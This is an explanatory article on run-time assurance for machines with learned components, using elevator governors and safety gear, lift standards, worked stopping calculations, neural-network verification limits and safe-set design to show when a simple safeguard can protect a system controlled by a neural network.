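# Run-time assurance for systems with learned components

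## What run-time assurance is, shown on an elevator

Run-time assurance is a way of keeping a machine safe while it operates. One part, which engineers do not fully trust, does the machine's ordinary work. A second, simpler part watches for signs that the machine is heading into danger and, when they appear, triggers a corrective action that engineers verified beforehand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, centres the method on separating safety from every other goal. The main controller pursues performance, and the safeguard overrides it only when safety requires it.

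The more familiar approach is design-time assurance, which means gathering evidence through analysis, proof and testing that each component does what it should before anyone uses the machine. This suits a simple controller much better than a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience, such as a neural network. Usually nobody can show in advance that a learned component will behave safely in every situation. With run-time assurance, engineers verify the safeguard instead, which is a smaller job. Hobbs and colleagues set the condition that the safeguard should add to whatever confidence people already have in the main controller, not replace it altogether.

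The idea of run-time assurance is much older than neural networks. The emergency brake on an elevator is a purely mechanical version that most people have relied on for their safety.

### From the governor rope to the buffers

A high-rise elevator car hangs from far more steel cables than it needs, even when full. The cables pass over a grooved wheel, which a motor turns, and a counterweight hangs from their other end. A computer called the controller sets the motor's speed using sensors that detect how fast the car is moving, where it is and whether the doors are locked.

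If the car begins to descend too fast, the controller first changes the current to the motor so that the motor slows the car, according to *High-Rise Safety Systems*, Otis' description of its own equipment. If the car is still too fast, the controller cuts power to the motor and the machine brake closes on the motor shaft. Springs press this brake shut and electricity holds it open, so it also closes if the power fails.

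Neither response helps much if the controller itself has gone wrong. The next device, the overspeed governor, works without the controller. A separate steel cable, the governor rope, connects the car to the governor's pulley in the machine room, so the pulley always turns at a rate that matches the car's speed. Flyweights inside the governor swing outward as the pulley spins faster. At a set speed, they swing far enough to trip a catch, which grabs the governor rope and holds it still.

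The car keeps moving down after the rope has stopped, so the rope pulls a lever on the car. The lever forces a set of clamps, called the safeties or safety gear, against the steel guide rails on either side, and the clamps bring the car to a halt. If the car reaches the bottom of the shaft before the clamps have stopped it, it lands on buffers, which work like large shock absorbers and need no trigger.

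### The four parts

Engineers usually divide a run-time assurance system into four parts. The *primary controller* normally runs the system. In the elevator it is the computer that drives the motor; in other systems it may be a neural network or a human pilot. The *monitor* checks whether the system is about to become unsafe. The elevator's monitor is the governor's pulley and flyweights. The *switching logic*, which in the elevator is a catch with two positions, determines whether the primary controller or the backup has command. The *backup controller*, or in simpler systems a fixed recovery action, brings the system out of danger, as the clamps do in the elevator. The last three parts together make up the safeguard.

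Once the clamps have stopped the car, they do not release by themselves. Under the 2014 text of EN 81-20, the European standard for passenger lifts (copy hosted by SafetyCulture), someone has to raise the car to free the clamps, and a competent maintenance person then has to return the lift to service. Switching the power off and on again is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of design latched, as opposed to an unlatched design, which gives control back to the primary controller as soon as the danger has passed.

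The arrangement is attractive for learned components because the safeguard does not depend on how the primary controller works. Suppose a building's owner replaced the elevator's computer with a neural network trained to shorten waiting times, and let it set the motor's speed. Nobody would have to redesign or retest the governor, either then or after the network's next update.

The governor would still protect passengers only from going down too fast. A badly trained network might move the car away from a landing with the doors open, too slowly to trip the flyweights. EN 81-20 treats that as a separate danger and requires a separate safeguard. This safeguard must detect the movement by the time the car leaves the zone where its doors can unlock, and must stop the car within 1.20 metres of the landing. Because a safeguard covers the dangers its designers thought of, each new danger may need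 its own monitor.

### How fast is too fast

The speed at which the governor trips is a trigger threshold, the measured value at which a monitor starts corrective action. If the threshold is too close to normal speed, the elevator stops unnecessarily, and if it is too far above normal speed, the car has more energy than the clamps can safely absorb by the time they engage.

In the 2014 text of EN 81-20 the governor must trip at no less than 115 per cent of the rated speed, the speed for which the manufacturer designed the lift. For lifts rated above 1 m/s, which need clamps that brake with a controlled force, the tripping speed must also be below

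1.25 v + 0.25 / v

metres per second, where v is the rated speed. A car rated at 2.5 m/s must therefore trip somewhere between 2.875 and 3.225 m/s. The standard recommends staying close to the upper figure for these faster lifts.

American rules give nearly the same band. *Section 3036* of the California Code of Regulations, which covers elevators with installation contracts dated before October 25, 1998, again sets the minimum at 115 per cent. For a car rated at 500 feet per minute (2.54 m/s), it sets the maximum at 625 feet per minute (3.18 m/s). For newer elevators, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Speed Governors* (1998) incorporates the governor section of the national elevator code, ASME A17.1-1996, into state law by reference.

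The European standard is less legally binding. According to Tanno's *Understanding the Requirements of the New EN-81 Standards*, the standards are guidelines that manufacturers may depart from at their own legal risk. A lift built to EN 81-20 is presumed to meet the EU's Lifts Directive. EN ISO 8100-1, published in Britain as BSI's *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods* (2026), superseded EN 81-20 in June 2026, and conflicting national standards must be withdrawn by June 2029. The Estonian standards body withdrew the 2020 edition of EN 81-20 in October 2026, but according to EVS's *Safety rules for the construction and installation of lifts* (2020), that edition still gives a presumption of conformity until the change is published in the EU's Official Journal.

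Both sets of rules put a milder response ahead of the clamps. In California, on cars rated above 150 and up to 500 feet per minute, a switch on the governor must cut the motor's power at no more than 90 per cent of the speed at which the governor trips. If the governor on a 500-feet-per-minute car were set to trip at the 115 per cent minimum, or 575 feet per minute, the switch would have to open by about 517, only 17 above normal running speed. A margin that thin causes false alarms. In British Columbia, a switch was set to open at 370 feet per minute on an elevator that ran at 354. It opened when nothing was wrong, and the emergency stop trapped a passenger, according to the provincial regulator's report, Technical Safety BC's *Tripped overspeed governor electrical switch initates emergency stop; entraps elevator passenger*.

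The governor is simple enough to test directly, and no comparable test exists for a neural network. California's inspectors can take the rope off and spin the governor by hand, or with a motor, until it trips. A seal on the adjuster shows whether anyone has changed the setting since the test.

### A worked example

Take a car rated at 2.5 m/s whose governor trips at the minimum, 2.875 m/s. Imagine that every cable breaks while the car is standing at a floor. It falls with the acceleration of gravity, g = 9.81 m/s², and reaches the tripping speed after

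t = v / g = 2.875 / 9.81 ≈ 0.29 s

having fallen

d = v² / 2g = 2.875² / 19.62 ≈ 0.42 m.

If the cables break while the car is descending at its rated speed, it needs to gain only another 0.375 m/s. It does so in about 0.04 seconds, while falling about 10 centimetres.

The clamps grip only after a delay. A governor may be able to catch its rope only at certain points in the pulley's turn, and EN 81-20 allows up to 250 millimetres of rope travel between them. Over that distance, a car in free fall speeds up from 2.875 to about 3.63 m/s. Tanno notes a similar problem with upward overspeed, where delays in sensing, triggering and moving the brake mean that the car has always passed the tripping speed before braking begins. Anyone who sets a threshold has to allow for the speed the machine will gain after crossing it.

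The clamps must then slow a fully loaded, free-falling car at an average of 0.2 to 1 g. *Uncontrolled Overspeed* (Andrew, 2023) gives about 0.6 g as good practice. At that rate, a car moving at 3.63 m/s stops in 1.1 metres, so it falls about 1.8 metres in total after the cables break. The manufacturer TK Elevator mentions a stop of about 6.5 inches once the clamps engage, but that figure must be for a slower car, because even at 1 g a car can stop in that distance only from about 1.8 m/s or less.

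Andrew calls free fall, the failure passengers fear, almost unknown. It is more likely that the machine brake fails while the cables hold, and a full car runs away because it outweighs its counterweight. Andrew's equations give an acceleration of one seventh of g, or 1.4 m/s², if the empty car weighs as much as its rated load and the counterweight balances the car plus half that load. From a standstill, the car takes about two seconds and nearly three metres to reach 2.875 m/s, the same speed at which the governor tripped before.

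### Why the brake works so well

The brake is reliable largely because it only has to measure speed, which is enough to distinguish a safe descent from a dangerous one. A spinning weight can measure speed without electronics.

A governor also responds to excess speed whatever its cause. Elisha Otis's original safety brake, invented in 1852, reacted to a slack rope. As Andrew points out, it detected one particular failure and did not wait for the car to speed up. That made it quick, but a car whose rope was intact could run away without setting it off. A governor trips whether the cables have snapped, the machine brake has worn out or the controller has commanded the wrong speed. Designers don't have to list the possible faults in advance, which matters a great deal when the primary controller is a network, because nobody can list the ways it might fail.

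The brake is also independent of the equipment it backs up. Its clamps grip the rails and are set by the car's own motion, so they don't need the cables, the motor or a power supply. EN 81-20 forbids tripping the clamps with any electrical, hydraulic or pneumatic device.

A stationary elevator is safe. Engineers call this a fallback state, one in which the system can remain without coming to harm. Passengers may be stuck for an hour, but no further action is needed from the safeguard.

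The safety clamps have limits. A lightly loaded car weighs less than its counterweight, so if the machine brake fails, the car runs away upwards, and clamps built to stop a descent cannot stop it. Andrew describes cars that struck the top of the shaft this way, and MSHA, the US mine-safety agency, has reported similar crashes in mine elevators. EN 81-20 now requires separate protection against upward overspeed. A clamp stop can also be violent. If clamps stop a falling, fully loaded car at 1 g, Andrew's formula gives 3 g for the same car when empty, assuming the empty car weighs as much as its rated load. Andrew worries about the effect on a frail passenger travelling alone. The clamps also have a rated capacity. In a Hong Kong accident investigated by EMSD, the government's engineering department, a lift was carrying between 125.5 and 132 per cent of its rated load. Its brake slipped, the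 governor tripped and the clamps engaged, but they only slowed the car.

### Cars, aircraft and robots

An elevator is one of the easiest cases for run-time assurance because it moves along one line, in a shaft that nothing else enters. Other machines meet only some of these conditions.

| Condition | Car | Aircraft | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measured quantity signals the danger | No | Rarely | Sometimes, for a simple task |
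| The cause does not matter | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
| The safeguard is independent of the main controller | In part | In part | In part |
| Standing still is safe | Often | No, for fixed wings | Yes on wheels, no in mid-stride |

A car's monitor has to consider speed and distance together, because no single speed separates safe from dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but is certain to. At the same speed on an empty road, the car might be safe. The braking distance also changes with the grip of the road. An aircraft's monitor has to compare the path ahead with the shape of the ground. One example is Auto GCAS, which pulls a fighter jet up when it is about to hit terrain.

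The elevator feature that carries over best to other systems is that the protection works whatever caused the fault. The Robotarium is a laboratory where outside researchers upload their own programs to drive a group of small wheeled robots. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its operators treat each program as a black box, without trying to check it, and correct any command that would make two robots collide. The protection can fail when a fault also affects the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a failed navigation unit could lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

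That risk exists because it is hard to make a safeguard fully independent in machines other than elevators. Designers can duplicate the sensors and computers, at extra cost, but they can rarely give the safeguard its own way of moving the machine. A car's emergency braking system has to use the same tyres as the driver. An aircraft's safeguard and its normal controller command the same control surfaces, and a robot arm usually has one motor at each joint.

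The lack of a safe standstill changes the design most. Cars and aircraft that can land vertically can stop somewhere safe, although a car stopped in a fast lane is itself a hazard. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air without falling. Hobbs and colleagues write that an aircraft can instead circle at a safe height, and a spacecraft can hold an orbit that keeps clear of its neighbours. In both cases the backup controller has to keep working for as long as the emergency lasts, so there is much more to verify than with a clamp that closes once.

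### Origins and names

The mechanical safety system began with Otis's brake in 1852, and Charles R. Otis added the governor in 1878. Early safeties could engage by mistake. Elevator World's *History of the Safety Gear* describes some with knife blades that cut into timber guide rails. A blade running too close to the wood, or a build-up of dirt, could set them off.

The version for computers came out of control engineering in the 1990s. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 paper in which Seto and co-workers described the Simplex architecture, which switches from an unverified primary controller to a verified backup. The name is older than that paper, since Hobbs and colleagues cite a 1996 technical report on the Simplex architecture. In 2001 Lui Sha discussed the design in an aerospace setting and summed it up as using simplicity to control complexity.

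Nagarajan and colleagues credit Clark and others at the US Air Force Research Laboratory with applying the term "run time assurance" to this framework in 2013. The phrase had already appeared in the titles of papers from 1999 and 2010 that Hobbs and colleagues cite. In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM published F3269-17, which brought the method into aviation as a standard practice for unmanned aircraft. In the standard, the primary controller is called the "complex function", the backup is the "recovery function", and a "safety monitor" and an "RTA switch" sit between them.

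Other fields have developed similar designs under other names. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers call the mechanism a *shield*. Aircraft designers use the term *envelope protection* when the flight computer keeps the pilot within the speeds and angles the aircraft can withstand. Some software engineers call the intervening component an *enforcer*. *Safety filter* varies most in meaning. Hobbs and colleagues use it for the whole family, including Simplex designs. In a narrower sense, it means a design that never hands over control and instead changes an unsafe command by the smallest amount that makes it safe.

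## Why a learned component cannot be vouched for in advance, and when a safeguard is the right remedy

No generic safety guarantee exists for learned components. Such a guarantee would cover any controller a learning algorithm produced, in any conditions where the controller was later used. With one, engineers could do without a safeguard, and a manufacturer could install a retrained network without gathering new evidence.

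Statistical learning theory comes closest to vouching for a learned component in advance. Some of its theorems cover any network that a training algorithm might pick from a given family. But they assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training examples, and they bound only the average error rate. A component with a low average error rate can still make rare errors, and in an aircraft one of these can be fatal.

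### Examples in place of a specification

In conventional safety-critical software, an engineer can trace each piece of code back to the requirement it serves. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* describes how civil aviation depends on this. Engineers refine what the system must do and what could go wrong into a specification precise enough to check, which Goodloe calls an actionable specification, and then write the program from it. For the most critical flight software, the DO-178C guidelines also require tests that make every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, take each possible outcome.

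Engineers cannot trace anything comparable in a neural network. Training adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called parameters, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. No single parameter corresponds to a rule such as "stop before the wall". In Goodloe's phrase, the data is the algorithm. Yet even many gigabytes of bird photographs do not specify what a hummingbird is. Testers can check that their inputs activate every neuron, but this is easy to achieve and they learn very little from it.

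Good results on the training examples don't show how a network will handle unfamiliar inputs. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe several uncertainties that accumulate. The examples may not represent the conditions the system will work in. The search for good parameters is partly random, so a network can get even a training example wrong. Nobody can predict well how it will generalise to other inputs, and changing one pixel sometimes changes an image classifier's answer.

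Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, which they attribute to a rare combination of a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Carmakers try to anticipate such cases by collecting driving scenarios from fleets of real and simulated vehicles, but nobody can tell when the collection is large enough.

### How long a test would have to run

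A long enough record of safe operation would be good evidence even without a specification. Hobbs and colleagues note that in commercial aviation a catastrophic failure has to be "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion flight hours.

Suppose that a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that the testers start with no idea what λ is, so they treat every value as equally likely. After n hours without a failure, the chance that the component survives another t hours is

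∫₀^∞ n e^(−nλ) · e^(−λt) dλ = n / (n + t).

The first factor is the weight given to each failure rate after n hours without failure, and it is small for high rates. The second is the chance of surviving another t hours at that rate. When t equals n, the result is one half, so a component's record alone gives only even odds that it will run without failing for as long again, however long it has already run.

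Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply this rule to the aviation target. To have even odds of running another billion hours without a catastrophe, a system must first run a billion hours without one, which is about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Even odds are far too weak for an airliner, and nine-in-ten odds would take nine billion hours. A more practical test, with 1,000 copies running for one year, gives 8.76 million hours. If those hours pass without a catastrophe, the chance that the next billion will too is below 1 per cent by the same rule.

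These hours are valid evidence only if the test conditions resemble those in service. Retraining produces a different network, so the count of hours has to start again.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary flight software, yet regulators approve it because testing is only part of the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the rest comes from a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. If this analysis makes engineers 90 per cent sure, before any testing, that a program contains no fault that could crash the aircraft, then the program has at least a 90 per cent chance of causing no crash, however many hours it flies.

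Bloomfield and Rushby consider that kind of understanding infeasible for learned components at present, because developers shape a network's behaviour by experiment and cannot interpret its inner workings. Testing would therefore have to provide nearly all the confidence in the component, which it cannot do.

### What can be proved about a particular network

Engineers can sometimes prove a property of a network after training it. The tools usually take a range of inputs and compute, layer by layer, bounds on each neuron's output.

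A toy network takes a single input x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Another outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two, and a safety rule requires the sum to stay below 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so a tool that considers the neurons separately can prove only that the sum is at most 2, which is too loose to show that the rule holds. The tool then splits the input range at zero. On each half, one of the neurons outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1 and the rule holds.

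Larger networks may need a split for many of their neurons, and each split can double the number of cases. At worst, a network with 300 neurons could require 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good tools avoid most of the splitting, but the amount of computation still grows steeply with network size.

An annual competition gives a fair picture of what neural network verification tools can attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 sets, and still calls neural network verification an open problem. Four of the 2026 problem sets show the trade-off between network size and the breadth of the property being checked.

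| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety conditions hold at every state in a bounded space of two to six dimensions |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice, each over part of the range of five inputs |
| Small vision transformers, which label images | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
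| VGG16, which labels images | 138 million | The label stays the same when selected pixels of a chosen image change |

The problems that cover a controller's entire operating range involve the smallest networks. The vision transformers have fewer layers than usual, because full-sized ones are so hard to verify, and label only about 60 per cent of test images correctly. VGG16 is a full-sized network, but all 18 of its problems concern changes to particular images.

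Most of the image problems test what researchers call local robustness. Goodloe gives the usual definition. A network N is robust around an input x₀ if

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ implies N(x) = N(x₀),

so that no input within a distance δ of x₀ receives a different label. The property is popular partly because it is one of the few that anyone can state precisely for an image classifier. It has little to do with safety in the ordinary sense. A network that labels a pedestrian as a shadow, and does so consistently for every similar image, satisfies the definition. A proof around one photograph also leaves open what happens with the next.

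Even this limited property is hard to prove. Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained to make such proofs easier. One network labelled 83.54 per cent of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For only 66.04 per cent of the photographs could the leading tool prove that the label was right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.19 and 35.49 per cent. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems across six networks, with up to 1,000 seconds allowed for each problem.

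A proof also depends on the software that produced it. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run real networks, so an answer close to the boundary can change with the hardware. The competition's organisers tightened their rules in 2026 because the old allowance for rounding could in principle have let two contradictory answers both count as correct. Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. To expose them, the competition includes problems with known answers, and a wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10.

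The size limits may rise quickly. A team at Stony Brook University took second place in 2026 with a verifier it had built in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent. But faster tools will not supply missing specifications. ACAS Xu has rules to check because, as Goodloe points out, engineers already knew how to build collision-avoidance systems by conventional means. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) find severe difficulties with both scale and specification for large general-purpose models, which developers now build into some vehicles and robots.

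Another approach is to build the network so that it cannot output a forbidden command. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, do this with a special final stage. Their method uses a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set, the states from which the machine can be kept within the rules for good, and zero at its edge. Every command must satisfy

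dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α(h) is zero at the edge. The machine may therefore approach the edge but may not cross it. If the network's first choice of command meets this condition and the limits of the motors, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise the final stage calculates several corrected commands, discards any that break a constraint and outputs the one closest to the original.

This method comes closer to a generic guarantee than the verification tools do, because its guarantee holds whatever parameters training produces. But the guarantee still depends on certain conditions. Zhao and colleagues assume that the designer has an accurate model of how the machine moves, has already found a valid h, and can count on at least one permitted command in every state. They tested the method in simulation. Finding h is much of the work of designing a safeguard, so the method in effect moves the safeguard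 into the network's last stage.

### Guards around the learned part, or trust in the part itself

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives engineers can take. From a dependability perspective, engineers trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that guard it. From a trustworthiness perspective, they seek confidence in the component itself through careful training, testing and analysis.

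The case for guards starts with how far learned components fall short of the required reliability. If better training cuts a component's failures from 5 per cent of demands to 0.1 per cent, its failure rate is 50 times lower but still a million times higher than one in a billion. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome such improvements but deny that they amount to assurance, which requires a justified limit on how often the system will fail. They also complain that work on trustworthiness often lacks a realistic assessment of the possible harm and of the confidence needed for the application.

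Guards avoid this problem because conventional methods can show that they work, so the argument for the whole system needs only weak assumptions about the learned part. Engineers have long handled bought-in software of uncertain origin in much the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that as systems contain more AI, attention tends to move from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they consider the opposite of what is needed.

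One argument for working on the component itself is that a guard can detect only some failures. A guard for a self-driving car has to find the other vehicles and the pedestrians, which generally takes learned perception, so the designers still have to place some trust in a learned component. Many failures also cannot be caught by a simple rule. For example, a wrong image label looks like any other output unless something else can recognise what is in the picture.

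Rueß and Burton accept that a trusted conventional channel can take over from a learned one, but they think this suits only a rather small class of systems, mainly conventional automation with some learned functions added. Their example of a harder case is automatic emergency braking. The car must act faster than a human could, and braking when nothing is wrong can itself cause a crash, so the system must judge the road ahead correctly as well as have a trusted way of braking. They propose measuring the uncertainty in the learned component's output and reducing it, for instance by having the car gather more sensor data before it brakes.

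Their objection is sound for machines that work among people and traffic. It is weaker where a direct measurement reveals the danger, as altitude and position often do. Four years later, Zheng and colleagues still put a monitor and a verified backup controller around some of the least predictable learned components.

Bloomfield and Rushby regard the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, which runs from designs whose safety argument doesn't depend on the learned component's reliability at all to those whose argument depends on it entirely. Most practical designs fall in between, because a guard may itself contain a learned part that needs a simpler guard behind it, and so on down to a guard that engineers can verify by conventional means. In a car, for example, a learned object detector might check the planned route, backed up by a simple radar rule that brakes for any solid object close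 ahead.

The middle of the spectrum is useful because testing can support modest claims. By the same formula as before, a component that has handled 9,000 demands without a failure has a nine-in-ten chance of handling the next 1,000 without one. A team can run that test in weeks or months. This modest level of reliability may be enough if the component has a good safeguard behind it and the two do not tend to fail together.

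### Deciding whether to use a safeguard

Hobbs and colleagues favour run-time assurance but warn that it does not solve every problem, and they offer questions to ask before adopting it. The first is whether a simple controller could meet the requirements. If it could, simulation and testing can give enough confidence in it, and the learned component and its safeguard are both unnecessary. Rueß and Burton also consider returning to well-understood control a respectable option when a learned prototype would be too costly to make safe.

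The case for using the imagined network to set an elevator's motor speed fails at this point, because conventional controllers already do the job well. The elevator would still keep its governor, because cables and brakes can fail no matter what controls the motor.

It may still be possible to verify a complex controller exhaustively. A network the size of those in ACAS Xu, with clear rules and few inputs, is a plausible candidate. Hobbs and colleagues would leave the safeguard out if the proof covered every relevant danger. A team that expects to retrain often might still prefer a safeguard, because every new version of the network would need a new proof.

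The system must also be critical to safety or to the success of a mission. A network that chooses which elevator answers a call can make people wait longer but cannot make the elevator fall, so a safeguard around it would add needless complexity. Hobbs and colleagues consider run-time assurance appropriate when the system is critical, only a complex or learned controller can do the job, and neither testing nor analysis can certify that controller.

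Goodloe's work suggests that a safeguard is also suitable only if someone can state the danger in a form that a monitor can check. A monitor can check that a learned autopilot keeps an aircraft inside a fixed boundary, so the autopilot is a good candidate for a safeguard. A network that diagnoses disease from scans is a poor candidate, because no simple rule separates a right diagnosis from a wrong one. For systems like this, Rueß and Burton mention restricting what the learned function may do, so that its mistakes cause less harm. The network might, for example, only set the order in which doctors look at the scans.

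Even where a safeguard is the right remedy, it has drawbacks. Hobbs and colleagues list higher cost and complexity, more hardware and software that can fail, more testing and evidence for certification, and more places for an attacker to get in. The evidence has to cover the monitor, the switching logic, the backup controller, and the handover between controllers at speed. A faulty monitor can stop a healthy machine, as the overspeed switch did in British Columbia. An attacker who can falsify the monitor's readings could do the same, or could hide a real danger until it was too late to recover.

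## Defining the danger and the last moment to act

Designing a safeguard starts with turning the danger into a rule about quantities the machine can measure. For a car driving towards a wall, designers could express "do not crash" as the rule that the distance from the front bumper to the wall must stay above zero.

Hobbs and colleagues write every rule in the same form. Some function φ of the machine's state must never fall below zero:

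φ(x) ≥ 0.

The state x is the list of quantities that describe the machine at one moment, such as its position and speed. In one example, two aircraft fly in formation at the same height and must never come within 30 metres of each other. If the leader is at (x_L, y_L) and the wingman at (x_W, y_W), the rule is

√((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0.

The state here has eight quantities, because each aircraft has two coordinates and a speed along each of them. A machine may also have to follow several rules. Hobbs and colleagues require a spacecraft manoeuvring near another to keep a minimum distance and not run out of fuel, so the state must include the amount of fuel.

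The allowed set contains every state that breaks none of the rules. It is easy to write down but a poor guide to when the safeguard should act. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is still in the allowed set. It will hit the wall in about 14 milliseconds, and stopping in time would take a deceleration of about 167 g. Tyres on a dry road manage less than 1 g. If the monitor checked only whether the car was in the allowed set, it would trigger the brakes only at the moment of impact.

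### States from which recovery is still possible

The monitor needs to use the safe set, which contains only the allowed states from which the safeguard can still keep the system within the rules from then on. A car heading for a wall at 100 miles per hour leaves this set long before it comes within two feet of the wall.

A safe set lies entirely within the allowed set and is invariant, meaning that once the state is inside, the safeguard can keep it there. From each state in the set, some available action leads to another state in the set. As long as the safeguard chooses such actions, the system never breaks a rule.

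Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of invariant set. A set is *forward invariant* if one particular controller keeps the state inside it. It is *control invariant* if at least one controller could do so within the limits of the machine's motors and brakes. The largest control invariant set within the rules is called the *viability kernel*. Once the state is outside it, no controller can prevent a violation.

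A safe set therefore depends on the machine as well as the danger. Worn brakes shrink it even if the wall and the rule stay the same. Designers may also use a set smaller than the viability kernel, and often have to. The set of states in which the car is stopped in front of the wall is invariant, but a safeguard that enforced it would never let the car move. Designers want a set that is certainly invariant and still large enough for the primary controller to do its job.

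When there are several rules, designers have to consider them together, because an aircraft may be able to satisfy each one separately but not all at once. It might be able to avoid the ground by climbing and stay below the ceiling of its permitted airspace by descending, yet be in a place where the climb needed to avoid the ground takes it through the ceiling. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar conflict between ground avoidance and a geofence, a boundary on a map that the aircraft must not cross. A safeguard that handles the most urgent danger first can clear the ground and then cross the boundary.

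### The stopping calculation

For a car and a wall, the edge of the safe set follows from school physics. Suppose the car is moving at speed v and has a distance d left. There is a delay τ while the monitor detects the danger and the brakes take hold, and during it the car covers vτ at its original speed. It then slows at a constant rate a. It takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/2a. It stops before the wall if

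vτ + v²/2a ≤ d.

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a delay of 0.3 seconds covers 4.5 metres before the brakes take hold. On a dry road, where it can slow at 6 m/s², it needs another 18.75 metres to stop, for a total of 23.25 metres. On a wet road, where it can slow at only 3 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 37.5 metres and the total is 42 metres.

These totals are the last moments to act, and so the latest possible trigger thresholds. Suppose the designers set the threshold at 23.25 metres, after testing on dry roads, and the car then approaches the wall in the rain. When the brakes take hold, 18.75 metres remain. The car reaches the wall at

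√(15² − 2 × 3 × 18.75) = √112.5 ≈ 10.6 m/s,

or 38 km/h. Half the braking force over the same distance removes half of the car's kinetic energy, and because energy grows with the square of speed, the car still has about 70 per cent of its original speed.

Setting the threshold at 42 metres for every road would prevent this crash, but on a dry road the car would stop 18.75 metres short of the wall. In ordinary traffic it would often brake for things the driver had plenty of time to deal with. A single distance cannot suit both roads, so either the monitor needs an estimate of the grip or the car has to slow down in the wet. With 23.25 metres left and a deceleration of 3 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 10.9 m/s.

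Designers can also express the threshold as a time or a deceleration. The designers of Auto GCAS, the fighter-jet system, used the time left before it would be too late to recover. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that steer themselves within a lane on motorways and similar roads, uses deceleration. It defines a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid the collision. For a car travelling at 15 m/s, ignoring any delay in braking, a stationary obstacle meets that definition once it is within 22.5 metres.

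### The standard model

Control engineers usually study this problem in a simplified model called the double integrator. Hobbs and colleagues use it to compare different safeguards. The car's position is x₁, which is negative before the wall and 0 at the wall. Its speed is x₂, which is positive when it is moving towards the wall. The controller chooses an acceleration u between −1 and 1, in whatever units suit the machine:

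dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = u.

There is no delay, the hardest possible braking is 1, and the distance left is −x₁. The stopping condition becomes x₂²/2 ≤ −x₁. So when x₂ is above 0, the safe set is every state with

h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0.

When the car is standing still or moving away from the wall, every allowed state is safe. At a distance of 2, the highest safe speed towards the wall is 2. At a distance of 0.5, it is 1.

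To check that the set is invariant, differentiate h:

dh/dt = −2x₂ − 2x₂u = −2x₂(1 + u).

With full braking, u is −1 and h stays constant. A car that brakes fully from the edge of the set therefore moves along the edge and comes to rest just touching the wall. If it brakes any less, h becomes negative and a collision is inevitable. Hobbs and colleagues cite a general test, Nagumo's theorem. For sufficiently smooth systems, a set described by h ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when the controller never lets h decrease on the edge. Designers decide separately whether the safeguard should brake fully at the edge or adjust the command more gently.

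A computer checks the state only at intervals, so the last moment to act comes earlier than the formula gives. In one simulation, Hobbs and colleagues start the car from rest at x₁ = −1.75. The primary controller always demands full acceleration, and the safeguard runs ten times a second. After 1.3 seconds the car is at −0.905 with a speed of 1.3, so h is 0.12 and the car is still in the safe set. If the monitor allows another tenth of a second of acceleration, the car reaches −0.77 at a speed of 1.4, and h falls to −0.42. Even with full braking from there, the car collides at a speed of 0.65.

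The remedy is to check one step ahead. Before passing on a command, the monitor calculates the state the car would reach by the next check, and rejects the command if that state is outside the safe set. In this example, the monitor would reject the command at 1.3 seconds, and full braking would stop the car 0.06 from the wall.

### Computing the safe set beforehand

Few machines are simple enough for engineers to derive the edge of the safe set by hand. For the rest, they either compute it before the machine goes into use or have the monitor check each state as it arises by simulating a recovery. Hobbs and colleagues call these the explicit and implicit approaches.

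Most of the work is in computing the set beforehand, which means finding the function h. The monitor then only has to put the current measurements into a formula or look them up in a table, which even a small, old computer can do quickly.

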